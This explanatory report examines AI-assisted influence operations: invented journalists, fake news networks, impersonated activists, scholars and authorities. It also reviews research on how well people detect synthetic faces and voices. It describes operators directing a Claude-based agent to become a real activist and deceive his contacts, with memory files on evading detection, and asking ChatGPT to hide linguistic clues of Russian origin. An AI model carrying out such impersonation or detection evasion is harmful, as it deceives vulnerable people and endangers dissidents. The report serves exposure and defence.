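Other invented writers have had no known political purpose. In 2025 *Business Insider* and *Wired* removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", who seems not to have existed and whose work was probably AI-generated. It was unclear who was behind her, and there was no way to tell from the articles alone. In the Hoskins case, by contrast, OpenAI could see the instructions that the operators had typed.

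### Fake newsrooms and invented crowds

An operator can also invent the whole publication instead of persuading editors. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a commercial network it labels GTG-54002 (short for "Generative Threat Group"). The network had about 70 fake news sites with invented reporters, and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. It produced at least 8,913 articles, nearly 90 times as many as OpenAI found in Bogus Bylines, but attracted little real engagement.

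Operators who own the publication can print whatever they like, as often as they like, without risking rejection. A site with a plausible name and a page of staff biographies may convince someone who arrives through a link. But the site has no regular readers or reputation, and an editor's approval adds credibility only if the editor is independent. The 250 commenters could make the sites look busier, although they were no more independent than the reporters. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such networks are.

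A fake publication can gain credibility from real organisations even if it has few followers. In 2024 OpenAI described an operation with several websites that posed as British news brands. Most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram. Yet the brands seem to have arranged "information partnerships" with a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a group representing Californian chambers of commerce. These organisations published information about the partnerships, so a suspicious reader could have found a real school that seemed to vouch for the site.

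Some operators place articles in real publications without fully hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles. News sites in Latin America published the articles, almost always under an individual's name, and some sites linked that individual to a Chinese company. That link gave their readers a clue about the source, which readers of the *Star* did not have.

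An invented journalist needs a biography, a portrait and a style that stays consistent over many articles. A member of an invented crowd needs only a name, a picture and perhaps some old posts, because few people will look closely at any one account. The crowd's credibility depends on the accounts seeming to belong to different people who reached the same opinion separately.

Suppose a town proposes a new road and twelve residents comment on the local news page, nine against it and three in favour. An operator who adds 20 invented supporters raises apparent support from 3 out of 12 to 23 out of 32. No resident has changed their mind, but the opponents may now believe they are in the minority, and a councillor who reads the page may believe it too. The 20 comments can have this effect without making a good argument or a false statement about the road.

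A Malaysian platform that Anthropic labels GTG-84005 had the largest invented crowd in these cases, with roughly 1,000 accounts. With that many, an operator could send 20 different supporters to each of 50 discussions without reusing an account. Repetition is one of the easiest ways to detect a fake crowd. Older operations also often pasted identical text, but language models can word the same opinion in a thousand different ways. They do less to hide shared timing, such as the comments in Bogus Bylines that arrived minutes apart.

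However, an invented crowd matters only if real people see it and mistake it for public opinion, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many people were persuaded. A thousand accounts that mostly reply to one another have no outside audience, though likes from within the network can make the campaign look successful to whoever is paying for it.

### Invented reporters who interview real people

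Hoskins was an invented writer who appeared in real publications, while The Wire by Acutus, an American site, used invented reporters to bring real people into its own articles. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site had an automated system that drafted stories, reviewed them and emailed real people for quotations under fake bylines. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

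One recipient became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the reporter offered only a written interview. He forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who directs The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston ran the email through an AI-detection program and then examined all 94 articles in the site's archive. The program classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written. Johnston published the results in *Model Republic* and concluded that the reporter was machine-generated too.

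Detection programs make mistakes, and a real reporter can send an email that a chatbot wrote, so a high score doesn't by itself prove that the named reporter doesn't exist. The results for the whole archive make an automated system a much more likely explanation than an occasional shortcut. They don't show who ordered the interviews, and a link between the site and a political committee doesn't establish that the committee or OpenAI directed them. Johnston's organisation is a prominent critic of OpenAI, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but not to dismiss it.

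A person who answers such an email gives the site a real quotation from a real source, which it cannot honestly generate itself. Readers who look that person up and find that they exist may then assume that the reporter does too. The interviewee agreed to speak to someone they believed was a real journalist. If the questions are slanted, even a careful expert may find their words used to support an article they would never knowingly have helped with.

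The deception is easier to sustain by email, which gives the software as much time as it needs to reply. A telephone call would require a convincing voice and quick answers to unexpected questions, so insisting on one would have been a sensible test, although voice synthesis has made that test less reliable.

### Do invented personas change anyone's mind?

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, accepts that generative AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. She published it on 5 October, three days before OpenAI announced Bogus Bylines. The announcement doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI measured where the articles appeared and how people reacted online, but not what readers believed before and after reading them.

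The weak response to these campaigns is the first evidence that their effect is small. CyberScoop reports that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or responses on social media. The fake commenters also drew few responses, and GTG-54002 had little real engagement despite publishing thousands of articles. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write in *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report, that researchers had expected generative AI to produce more sophisticated campaigns. They found that production had become faster and larger, but their subtitle calls the material "AI slop".

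Many people who did read the Iranian articles, such as regular readers of *Common Dreams* or Middle East Monitor, probably already agreed with Hoskins that the war was a mistake. Real writers were making the same argument on the same sites, so about six more articles a month, spread over several publications, would have added little. The *Star* may have been the placement most likely to reach people who disagreed, since its publisher chose the column for a mostly conservative readership, but it was also one of the smallest.

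Counting reactions misses most readers, because they leave no trace that an outsider can see. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook, more than 544,000 on Instagram and about 355,000 on X, and some outlets promoted the articles to their followers. These numbers can't be added together, since the same person may follow all three accounts, and only a fraction of followers see any given post. But they show that the operators gained access to audiences thousands of times larger than a typical sockpuppet's.

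There is also evidence that AI-assisted propaganda can persuade its readers. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. But the researchers asked participants to read the articles, whereas an unknown site must first find readers.

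The evidence suggests that an invented byline matters mainly because it gets an article past an editor. Once published, the article probably persuades readers about as well as a similar one by a real freelancer, and a single opinion column is unlikely to change their views much. A better estimate would require asking similar readers about the war before and after the articles appeared, then comparing those who saw them with those who did not. Outlets could help by disclosing how many people opened each article, which would be more useful than the number of followers.

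An operation can do damage without changing anyone's opinion of the war. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of *Daily Kos*, told the *Washington Post* that the site's members were already accusing one another of being bots or fake accounts just for disagreeing. He expects the exposure of Hoskins to make this worse. A real freelance writer with a short biography, few published articles and an unpopular opinion now looks a good deal like Hoskins.

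## What changes when an influence operation uses real people's identities?

The people behind Ervin Hoskins had to invent a past for him before editors would publish him. An operator who impersonates a real person can skip that work, because the person already has a reputation, colleagues and friends. In a case that Anthropic published in September 2026, the operators impersonated real people to reach their friends.

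### An activist's Telegram account

Anthropic labels the operation GTG-84006 and links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The MEK is an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic and also opposes a return of the monarchy. Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets. Their material went through an approval committee, and they often referred to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic therefore thinks central direction is likely, but it could not verify how much control the leaders had.

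The operators shared an AI agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of tasks. Viktor had memory files listing banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing material without someone directing every session.

An operator had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by the activist, whom Anthropic does not name, and imitate his writing style. The operator told the agent in Persian that it was now that person, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic says the operators "cloned" his account, but doesn't explain whether they had access to the original or set up a lookalike.

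The operators used the impersonation to send a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. They also used it to collect information, analysing 51,944 archived messages and compiling psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They gathered more data from over 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic also describes the operation as recruiting inside Iran, but gives no number of recruits.

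An invented person could have sent the same headline, but the recipients would probably have ignored it. Suppose a teacher in Shiraz was once arrested at a protest. If a stranger writes to her about politics, he may work for the security services, so her safest response is to delete the message. If the message seems to come from an activist she has known for three years, it continues an old conversation, and she may tell him which of her colleagues sympathise with the protesters. An invented persona might win that much trust after a year of correspondence, if she replied at all. By using the activist's identity, the operators gained the trust he had built in private, and with it access to people who had good reason to avoid strangers.

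These people also had the most to lose. Iran has executed people it accused of belonging to the MEK, and a contact who thought they were writing to a friend had not chosen to take that risk. Anthropic does not report that anyone was arrested as a result. Still, a file listing dissidents by city and arrest history would endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained it.

The same operators also invented people. To promote the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president, they generated and animated avatars styled to look like average Iranians, gave them Persian voices, and hid that they were artificial. Viewers only had to believe that ordinary Iranians supported the plan, so they did not need to recognize the avatars. A well-known activist would have worked less well, because viewers would have seen one man with familiar opinions. The operators seem to have invented people when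 they needed a typical supporter and used a real person's identity when they needed to gain someone's trust.

### Scholars who had never heard of their institute

The International Burke Institute exploited experts' reputations rather than their relationships. It credited an article on migration to a professor of food science. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the institute's website had linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. *Fortune* reported that all 34 were credited to the wrong author, but OpenAI says this of only some of them. One of the misattributed articles, on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, was by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, but the website credited it to a professor at Nottingham.

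Even a correctly attributed article could mislead readers. The website carried a genuine article by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, and listed her as one of its experts. She told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. A reader who confirmed that she wrote the article might then have assumed that the rest of the page was accurate too.

The website surrounded its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia, and a series of hostile reports on Western countries with this scholarship. Copying the articles required no AI. The operators in Russia mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the website, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. However, one article on the website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had failed to translate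 a Slavic word for "traffic light".

Several of the people and organisations named on the website denied any connection with it. Brandt, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that the list of experts included at least three current and former council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The website also named UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

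The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. In a statement responding to the French newspaper *Le Monde*, it argued that other people's use of its work was not in itself "evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This is a reasonable reply to the evidence from ChatGPT, since anyone can promote a website. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how these people were related to the institute or to the operators in Russia. But the copied articles and the list of experts were on the institute's own website, so other people's use of its work doesn't explain them. According to Brandt, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial and had no person's name on it, and the institute lists no founder or leader.

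### A copied organisation and forged orders

An operator can also impersonate an organisation. In the case Anthropic calls GTG-84002, a single user directed Claude in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic links the campaign with high confidence to United Arab Emirates (UAE) government officials. Part of it concerned the war in Sudan, where UN human rights experts had criticised the UAE's conduct. The user compiled files on those experts and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. The user also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real human rights group and published reports written for the state.

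The user also wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. This would have misled delegates about whose interests the testimony served. They would have thought they were hearing from independent local witnesses, when the words came from an operation linked to a government with a stake in the war. Using a ghostwriter wasn't in itself deceptive, since many people who address the UN have help with their speeches, and that help doesn't make a witness's account untrue.

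Anthropic's account of this case contradicts itself twice. It describes the copied organisation as Swiss in one place and Sudanese in another. Its summary of trends mentions ghostwritten testimony "delivered" in a live session of the council, but the case study says Anthropic cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that someone prepared testimony for the UN.

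Russian operators in Latin America went further and gave orders in the name of public authorities. OpenAI exposed their operation, which it called Dark Clark, in October 2026. The operators claimed that in May they had used a fake email address to pose as the education directorate for Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the events were to refer to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Polish civilians during the Second World War. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

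*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators told their superiors some schools had obeyed and sent back photographs. If so, a journalist who telephoned one of these schools would have confirmed that the event took place, but would not have learned that the stated source of the order was false, because the school did not know.

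Schools in Ecuador received a similar message, according to BlackSeaNews (2026), a Ukrainian website that took its account from other outlets. The message told them to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. Some did, and the education minister condemned the ceremonies.

The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Yet Dark Clark also depended on an invented person. "Mia Clark", after whom the operation is named, hired and paid the unwitting local researchers of the Social Research Center. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original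 research.

### Where the trust comes from

Readers trusted Hoskins because an editor had published him. The real identities in these cases were already trusted, for different reasons. The activist's contacts knew him personally. Readers of the Burke website had probably never met Noam Chomsky, but they knew his name. Head teachers in Lima may not have known who worked at the education directorate, but they knew it had the authority to give them instructions.

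These differences affect how good an impersonation has to be. The activist's friends knew his opinions and how he wrote, which is presumably why the operators gave the agent thousands of his posts. The Burke website needed only a name, a photograph and an article. The email to the schools had to look official, but the head teachers did not have to find it persuasive. An invented government department would hardly have worked, since schools have no reason to obey an office they have never heard of.

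Trust borrowed from a real person is also harder to use for a new purpose. Hoskins's makers could give him any opinion they liked, but if the activist had suddenly seemed to praise his enemies, his friends would have wondered what was wrong. An impersonator has to stay close to what the real person might say, at least until the impersonator has got the information they want from the audience.

### How far the operations spread

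Neither impersonating real people nor inventing personas clearly rates higher on the Breakout Scale. The table includes the invented personas of Bogus Bylines and GTG-54002 for comparison. OpenAI rated its own cases and Anthropic rated the GTG cases.

| Operation | Real identities used | Invented identities used | Category |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bogus Bylines, articles | None known | Seven journalists | 4 |
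| Bogus Bylines, comments | None known | Social media commenters | 2 |
| GTG-54002 | None known | Reporters, news sites and commenters | 2 |
| GTG-84006 | An activist | Avatars of ordinary Iranians | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Scholars and UNICEF | Social media users and authors | Low 3 |
| GTG-84002 | A human rights organisation | About 300 influencer accounts | 3 |
| Dark Clark | Education authorities | "Mia Clark" | 5 |

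Dark Clark is the only operation OpenAI has rated that high, and the forged email to schools probably contributed, since it led to the stories that the Polish politician commented on. But how an operation distributes its material seems to explain the ratings better than the kind of identity it uses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and that those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the same difference among the campaigns in OpenAI's October report. Dark Clark and the Bogus Bylines articles got into real media, while GTG-54002 and GTG-84006 mostly used their own outlets and accounts.

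The scale is also a poor measure of private deception. GTG-84006 is in Category 2, the same category as Bogus Bylines, whose comments were barely noticed, even though GTG-84006's operators had deceived an activist's friends and compiled files on people at risk of arrest. In an earlier case called Vague Focus, OpenAI rated only the public-facing part of the operation because it had too little evidence to assess the covert attempts to manipulate people. Dark Clark is hard to rate for a different reason. Its school assemblies arguably fit Category 6, which includes operations that lead to concrete action, but they came from a direct order, and the scale was designed to track how a message spreads through public discussion.

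Impersonating an official body may itself raise an influence operation's rating. A ministry that learns of a forged order has to warn schools, and newspapers may report the warning. The warning is useful, but it also brings the story to people who had not heard it. Nobody has a duty to issue a statement about an invented freelance writer.

### Who can expose the deception

A real person who is impersonated can deny involvement. It took only a phone call from a journalist for Aaronson to contradict the Burke website, and anyone who searched for the article on Pakistan could find Samad's original. Exposing Hoskins was much harder, because no real Hoskins existed to deny writing the articles.

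This advantage depends on the depicted person finding out. One scholar on the Burke list learned of it only from a journalist, and the dead scholars on it could not object. According to BlackSeaNews, the hoax in Peru came to light about two months after the emails, when Ukraine's embassy, the target of the hoax, made an official inquiry. The education authority, which the operators had impersonated, had no reason to look for an order it had never sent.

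Private messages are harder still to discover. The activist could have exposed the false account if a friend had mentioned a conversation he had never had. But people who discuss forbidden politics in Iran have good reason to keep their conversations secret, and a cautious contact might delete them. That secrecy protected the activist's friends from the authorities, but it also protected the impersonator. A friend who had reason to be suspicious could have checked by calling the activist, or by asking the account about something he had never posted.

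In all these operations, AI companies could see evidence that the audience could not. Anthropic had the instruction telling Claude that it was now the activist. OpenAI could see less of the Burke operation because the website's articles did not come from ChatGPT. Its investigators traced the promotional posts to the website and then compared the articles there with published work, which anyone with a search engine could have done.

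### Who is left with the damage

Hoskins's makers could discard his name once OpenAI had exposed him, but the activist has to keep his own. He may have to persuade his friends that he did not send the false headline, and some of them may reasonably wonder which of his other messages were genuine. If they stop confiding in him, he loses the relationships that made him worth impersonating. His friends face a longer-lasting risk, because banning the operators' accounts does not erase any profiles the operators have already saved elsewhere.

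The damage to the scholars is probably smaller but could be awkward. Someone who finds Samad's article under the Nottingham professor's name may think the professor stole it, although the professor may have known nothing about it. Samad loses credit for his work. A false affiliation is unlikely to do much harm to people as famous as Chomsky and Fukuyama, and a quick denial from them would reach many people. But a less prominent academic may find the false page near the top of the search results for her name.

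The human rights organisation has more at stake, because it depends on people believing its reports. If it criticises the UAE again, officials could point to the forged reports and ask which ones are authentic. People may also doubt that real witnesses from Sudan wrote their own testimony. In Peru, a head teacher who once obeyed a false instruction may be slow to follow a genuine one, which could matter in an emergency.

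Invented personas can do lasting damage too. Oliver Taylor, who never existed, called a real couple terrorist sympathisers. The researchers whom "Mia Clark" hired may have done honest work, but their CVs now include a Russian front organisation. An operation with invented personas may harm particular people through what it says about them or gets them to do, whereas impersonation puts at least one person's or organisation's name at risk from the start.

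### What the published cases leave open

These four cases can't show how often influence operations impersonate real people. Anthropic selects notable and novel cases for its reports, and impersonating an activist to talk to his friends is more notable than running more fake commenters. An operator who impersonated someone by hand, or with a model running on their own computer, would leave nothing in either company's records. Impersonation in private messages is especially likely to be missing, since outside researchers can collect public posts but not Telegram conversations.

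We also cannot tell from these cases whether a copied identity is more persuasive than an invented one. Dark Clark had paid local staff and stories in established newspapers, so we cannot attribute its reach to impersonation alone. A fair test would send similar people the same message, either from an account impersonating a friend or from an invented stranger, but few ethics committees would allow it in Iran. For GTG-84006, Anthropic has not published what the contacts believed or did afterwards, so we don't know whether the messages had any effect.

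The operators' own reports are weak evidence of success. The people behind Dark Clark took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and BlackSeaNews writes that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could present as their work. The evidence for the Peruvian events is stronger than for the claims the operators made only to their superiors, because OpenAI confirmed the press stories about them.

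Outsiders also have to take much of the attribution on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the prompts and account records, publish extracts, and have an interest in how the public sees their products and security teams. This is no reason to assume they are wrong. OpenAI, for example, did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular organisation, even though it found possible links to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the Wagner mercenary group. But Anthropic's account of GTG-84002 contradicts itself on basic facts, such as which country the copied organisation came from, and readers cannot resolve the contradictions without access to the records.

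## Do audiences respond differently to invented people and copies of real ones?

Experiments allow a fairer comparison of invented and copied people than publicly reported influence operations do. Researchers have mostly measured whether people can tell a synthetic face or voice from a real one, whether they trust the person they see or hear, and whether that person changes their minds.

Believing a portrait is real, trusting the person it shows and doing what that person asks are separate responses, and one doesn't guarantee another. When Anna sees Daniel's generated portrait on the dating site, she may take it for a photograph and still think he looks shifty. She may suspect that software made the picture but trust him anyway, since plenty of honest people retouch their profile pictures. She may also trust him completely and still refuse to lend him $5,000.

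### Invented faces

In the best-known early test of invented faces, people did no better than chance at telling them from real ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, used 400 real portraits and 400 GAN-generated ones, matched for age, race, gender and general appearance. The 315 paid participants who judged faces from this set classified 48.2% correctly. Another 219 people, who first learned to look for common flaws and got feedback after each face, classified only 59.0% correctly.

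Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed these data and separated the faces by race. Participants had judged 69.5% of the synthetic White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the photographs of real White people. For other faces, both figures were about 51%. About 69% of the faces used to train the generator were White, which may explain why its White faces were the most convincing. Miller and colleagues call the effect "hyperrealism", and found it again when they showed the White faces to 124 White American adults. Those who mistook more of the synthetic faces for human ones also tended to be more confident.

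Both studies used faces from a type of GAN that newer generators have largely replaced, and results with newer generators vary widely. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT invent a person to match each of 96 real portraits, and 110 participants judged 43% of the pictures correctly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that 172 participants aged 18 to 30 judged 65.5% of faces correctly, half of which came from Adobe Firefly.

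Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers prepared the pictures. ChatGPT's portraits were cleaner than the real photographs, so Kramer and colleagues adjusted their colour, brightness and blur until the two sets looked alike. Many of Kim and Kim's participants said they relied on texture or a painting-like appearance, clues that such adjustments may hide. Also, two-thirds of the pictures in Kim and Kim's pool were synthetic, so if the experiment drew evenly from that pool, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

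Accuracy also varied widely with age. Among Kim and Kim's participants who used a phone, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points between ages 25 and 65. Among those who used a computer, the same gap was about 9 points. Older people, who report most of the money lost to romance fraud in the United States, may therefore be the least able to recognise that a suitor's portrait shows an invented person, particularly on a phone.

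Two recent tests of video generators did not focus on people, so they only hint at how viewers would judge an invented speaker. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 generated ones, some made with Google's Veo 3. Viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image as generated, but only 43% of those made from a written description. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged more than 16,000 generated videos of crises. They recognised 68.6% of the videos from openly available generators as fake, and 52.9% of those from proprietary ones. They also called 22.8% of the real videos fake, a serious mistake if the video shows a real emergency.

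### Faces that people already know

It would be reasonable to expect people who have watched Paul Rudd in films for thirty years to notice when something is wrong with a copy of him. An invented face only has to look like a plausible person, because viewers have no original to compare it with.

Kramer and colleagues tested this with pictures of 100 celebrities. ChatGPT would not draw celebrities by name, but when the researchers uploaded a photograph without naming the person, it usually produced a new picture of that person in a different pose. A new group of 115 participants judged one picture at a time, with the celebrity's name above it, and rated how well they had known the face before the experiment. Their judgments were correct 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

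Knowing a celebrity's face helped people recognise real photographs but did not help them spot synthetic ones. According to the researchers' statistical model, people who hardly knew the face recognised 59% of the real photographs as real, while those who knew it very well recognised 79%. The share of synthetic pictures that people spotted fell from 34% to 29% as familiarity increased. The researchers suggest that familiarity makes people tolerant, because someone who has seen an actor in many lights, at many ages and with several haircuts will accept one more variation.

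Comparing pictures helped participants more than remembering the celebrity's face did. When the researchers placed the doubtful picture between two photographs of the celebrity marked as real, a third group caught 56% of the fakes, up from 32% without the photographs. In a final test, participants saw three unmarked pictures and had to decide which one, if any, was synthetic. They picked out the fake in about a third of the sets that contained one, slightly better than the quarter expected from guessing. Audiences can therefore check a suspected fake of a celebrity against real pictures, which they cannot do with an invented person, but only if they have pictures they can trust.

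Participants scored 43% on the invented faces and 52% on the celebrities' faces, but this difference doesn't establish that invented faces fool people more often. Different people took the two tests. The invented faces also imitated snapshots from the photo site Flickr, while the celebrities' pictures imitated publicity photographs.

### Cloned and generic voices

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) directly compared cloned and invented voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They started with recordings of 40 real speakers and used ElevenLabs software to clone each speaker's voice from about four minutes of speech. They used the same software to create 40 generic voices, which imitated nobody in particular, by choosing a gender, age and accent to match each real speaker. Every voice read one sentence from the same short passage about rainbows.

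The researchers first tested the two kinds of voice separately, with 50 British listeners each. Listeners who heard generic voices mixed with real ones labelled 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones as human. Those who heard clones mixed with real voices labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real ones as human. The real recordings were identical in both tests, so the difference between 81% and 62% must have come from the voices they were mixed with or from the listeners. The researchers think the generic voices made the real ones sound more human by contrast, while the clones made listeners doubt every voice.

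To remove this problem, they played all 120 voices to another 50 listeners, who labelled 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices as human. In one sitting, the same listeners could often identify an invented voice as artificial, but could hardly tell a clone from a real recording.

This is the best evidence that copying a real person produces a more convincing result than inventing one, but it only compares two methods of making a voice. The listeners didn't know any of the 40 speakers, so they couldn't tell whether a clone sounded unlike the person it copied. The clones may have done better because each was modelled on a real person's speech, including anything odd or uneven about it, while the software built the generic voices from a few settings. The researchers collected their data in October 2024, and newer generic voices may have closed the gap.

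The researchers had also removed breaths, noise and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some of the signs that the real speakers were human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, kept such sounds, and their listeners did better. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans and asked 300 people to classify one clip at a time. The listeners correctly classified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Every listener correctly classified the same six clips, which were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Listeners also did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

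A fraudster who clones a voice also needs the listener to recognise whose voice it is. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 304 people, who heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were genuine and from one speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two real people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

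Even so, participants in this test were matching strangers' voices heard a few seconds apart. Deborah Del Mastro had to compare a voice on the telephone with her memory of her daughter's. Her years of hearing her daughter ought to have helped, but she was frightened, and a few seconds of crying gave her much less to compare than a spoken sentence would have. The 83% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of parents whom such a call would fool.

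### A habit of answering "real"

A person may call most fake speech real because they can't hear any difference, or because they hear a slight difference but assume that speech is genuine unless something is badly wrong. Researchers compare how people judge fake and real speech to tell these explanations apart.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans listened to 20 clips and marked any part that sounded artificial. Some clips were genuine, some were entirely synthetic, and others were genuine recordings with synthetic words spliced in. The researchers divided each clip into slices of a fifth of a second. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the slices in the entirely synthetic clips.

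Leaving a slice unmarked amounts to calling it real, so the listeners called 91.7% of the fully synthetic speech real. They marked genuine speech even less often, at just 3.6%, and so called 96.4% of it real. In signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such choices, the 96.4% is their hit rate (real speech called real) and the 91.7% is their false-alarm rate (synthetic speech called real).

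Listeners marked genuine slices at a rate of 36 per 1,000 and synthetic ones at a rate of 83 per 1,000. If they had heard no difference, the two rates would have been about the same. They were more than twice as likely to mark a synthetic slice, but they marked few slices of either kind.

The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

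Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means people treat real and synthetic material alike, and a higher number means they distinguish them better. For the fully synthetic speech, d′ is 1.80 − 1.39, or about 0.41. For the clones that Lavan and colleagues tested separately, with a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, it is 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.10. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners were therefore slightly better at telling synthetic speech from real speech, even though they accepted 92% of it as real and Lavan and colleagues' listeners accepted only 58% of the clones.

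This doesn't prove that one set of fakes was better than the other. Marking part of a recording takes more effort than clicking "human" or "AI", so some listeners may have left sections unmarked because they were tired. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the detection of fully synthetic speech as below chance, but 8.3% would be a poor score only for people who marked about half of everything. They also found that the group never correctly classified a fully synthetic clip, but their rule required marks on more than 70% of a clip for it to count as fully synthetic. The group classified all five fully synthetic clips as partly synthetic, so the listeners had noticed that something was wrong but underestimated how much of each clip was fake.

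A warning may make people more careful if they assume too readily that speech is real, although they will also reject more genuine calls. If they can't hear any difference between real and fake speech, a warning can only make them distrust everyone equally.

The table gives both rates for the main experiments. The figures for Kramer and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model, and those for Lavan and colleagues come from the test with all the voices together.

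| Study | Kind of fake | Real ones called real | Fakes called real |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Miller and colleagues | Invented White faces | 51% | 66% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Invented faces | 62% | 80% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrities' faces | 70% | 68% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Invented faces | 74% | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 56% | 49% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices | 72% | 39% |
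| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 72% | 70% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 67% | 39% |

Only the rows from Lavan and colleagues compare invented and copied people directly, with the same listeners, the same real recordings and the same type of material. Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on invented faces and cloned voices. Their participants may have done worse on the voices because the voices were copies, or because voices are harder to judge than faces. Skill at one task hardly predicted skill at the other. Participants had some idea of when they were right about a face, but none for voices.

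### Who looks or sounds trustworthy

People may trust a synthetic person more than a real one. Nightingale and Farid asked another 223 participants to rate faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average, so if the real faces had averaged 4, the synthetic ones would have averaged 4.3. Smiling can't explain the difference, because more of the real faces were smiling. The researchers suggest that synthetic faces resemble an average face, which people tend to find trustworthy.

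Lavan and colleagues found something similar with voices. Their listeners rated trustworthiness from 0 to 100 before learning that some voices were synthetic. Generic voices averaged 57.9, against 53.8 for the real speakers. In the separate test with clones, the clones averaged 58.9 and the real speakers 57.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Different listeners rated the generic voices and the clones, and the clones had the higher average, so these results don't show that people trust invented voices more than copied ones. The test that played both kinds to the same people did not measure trust.

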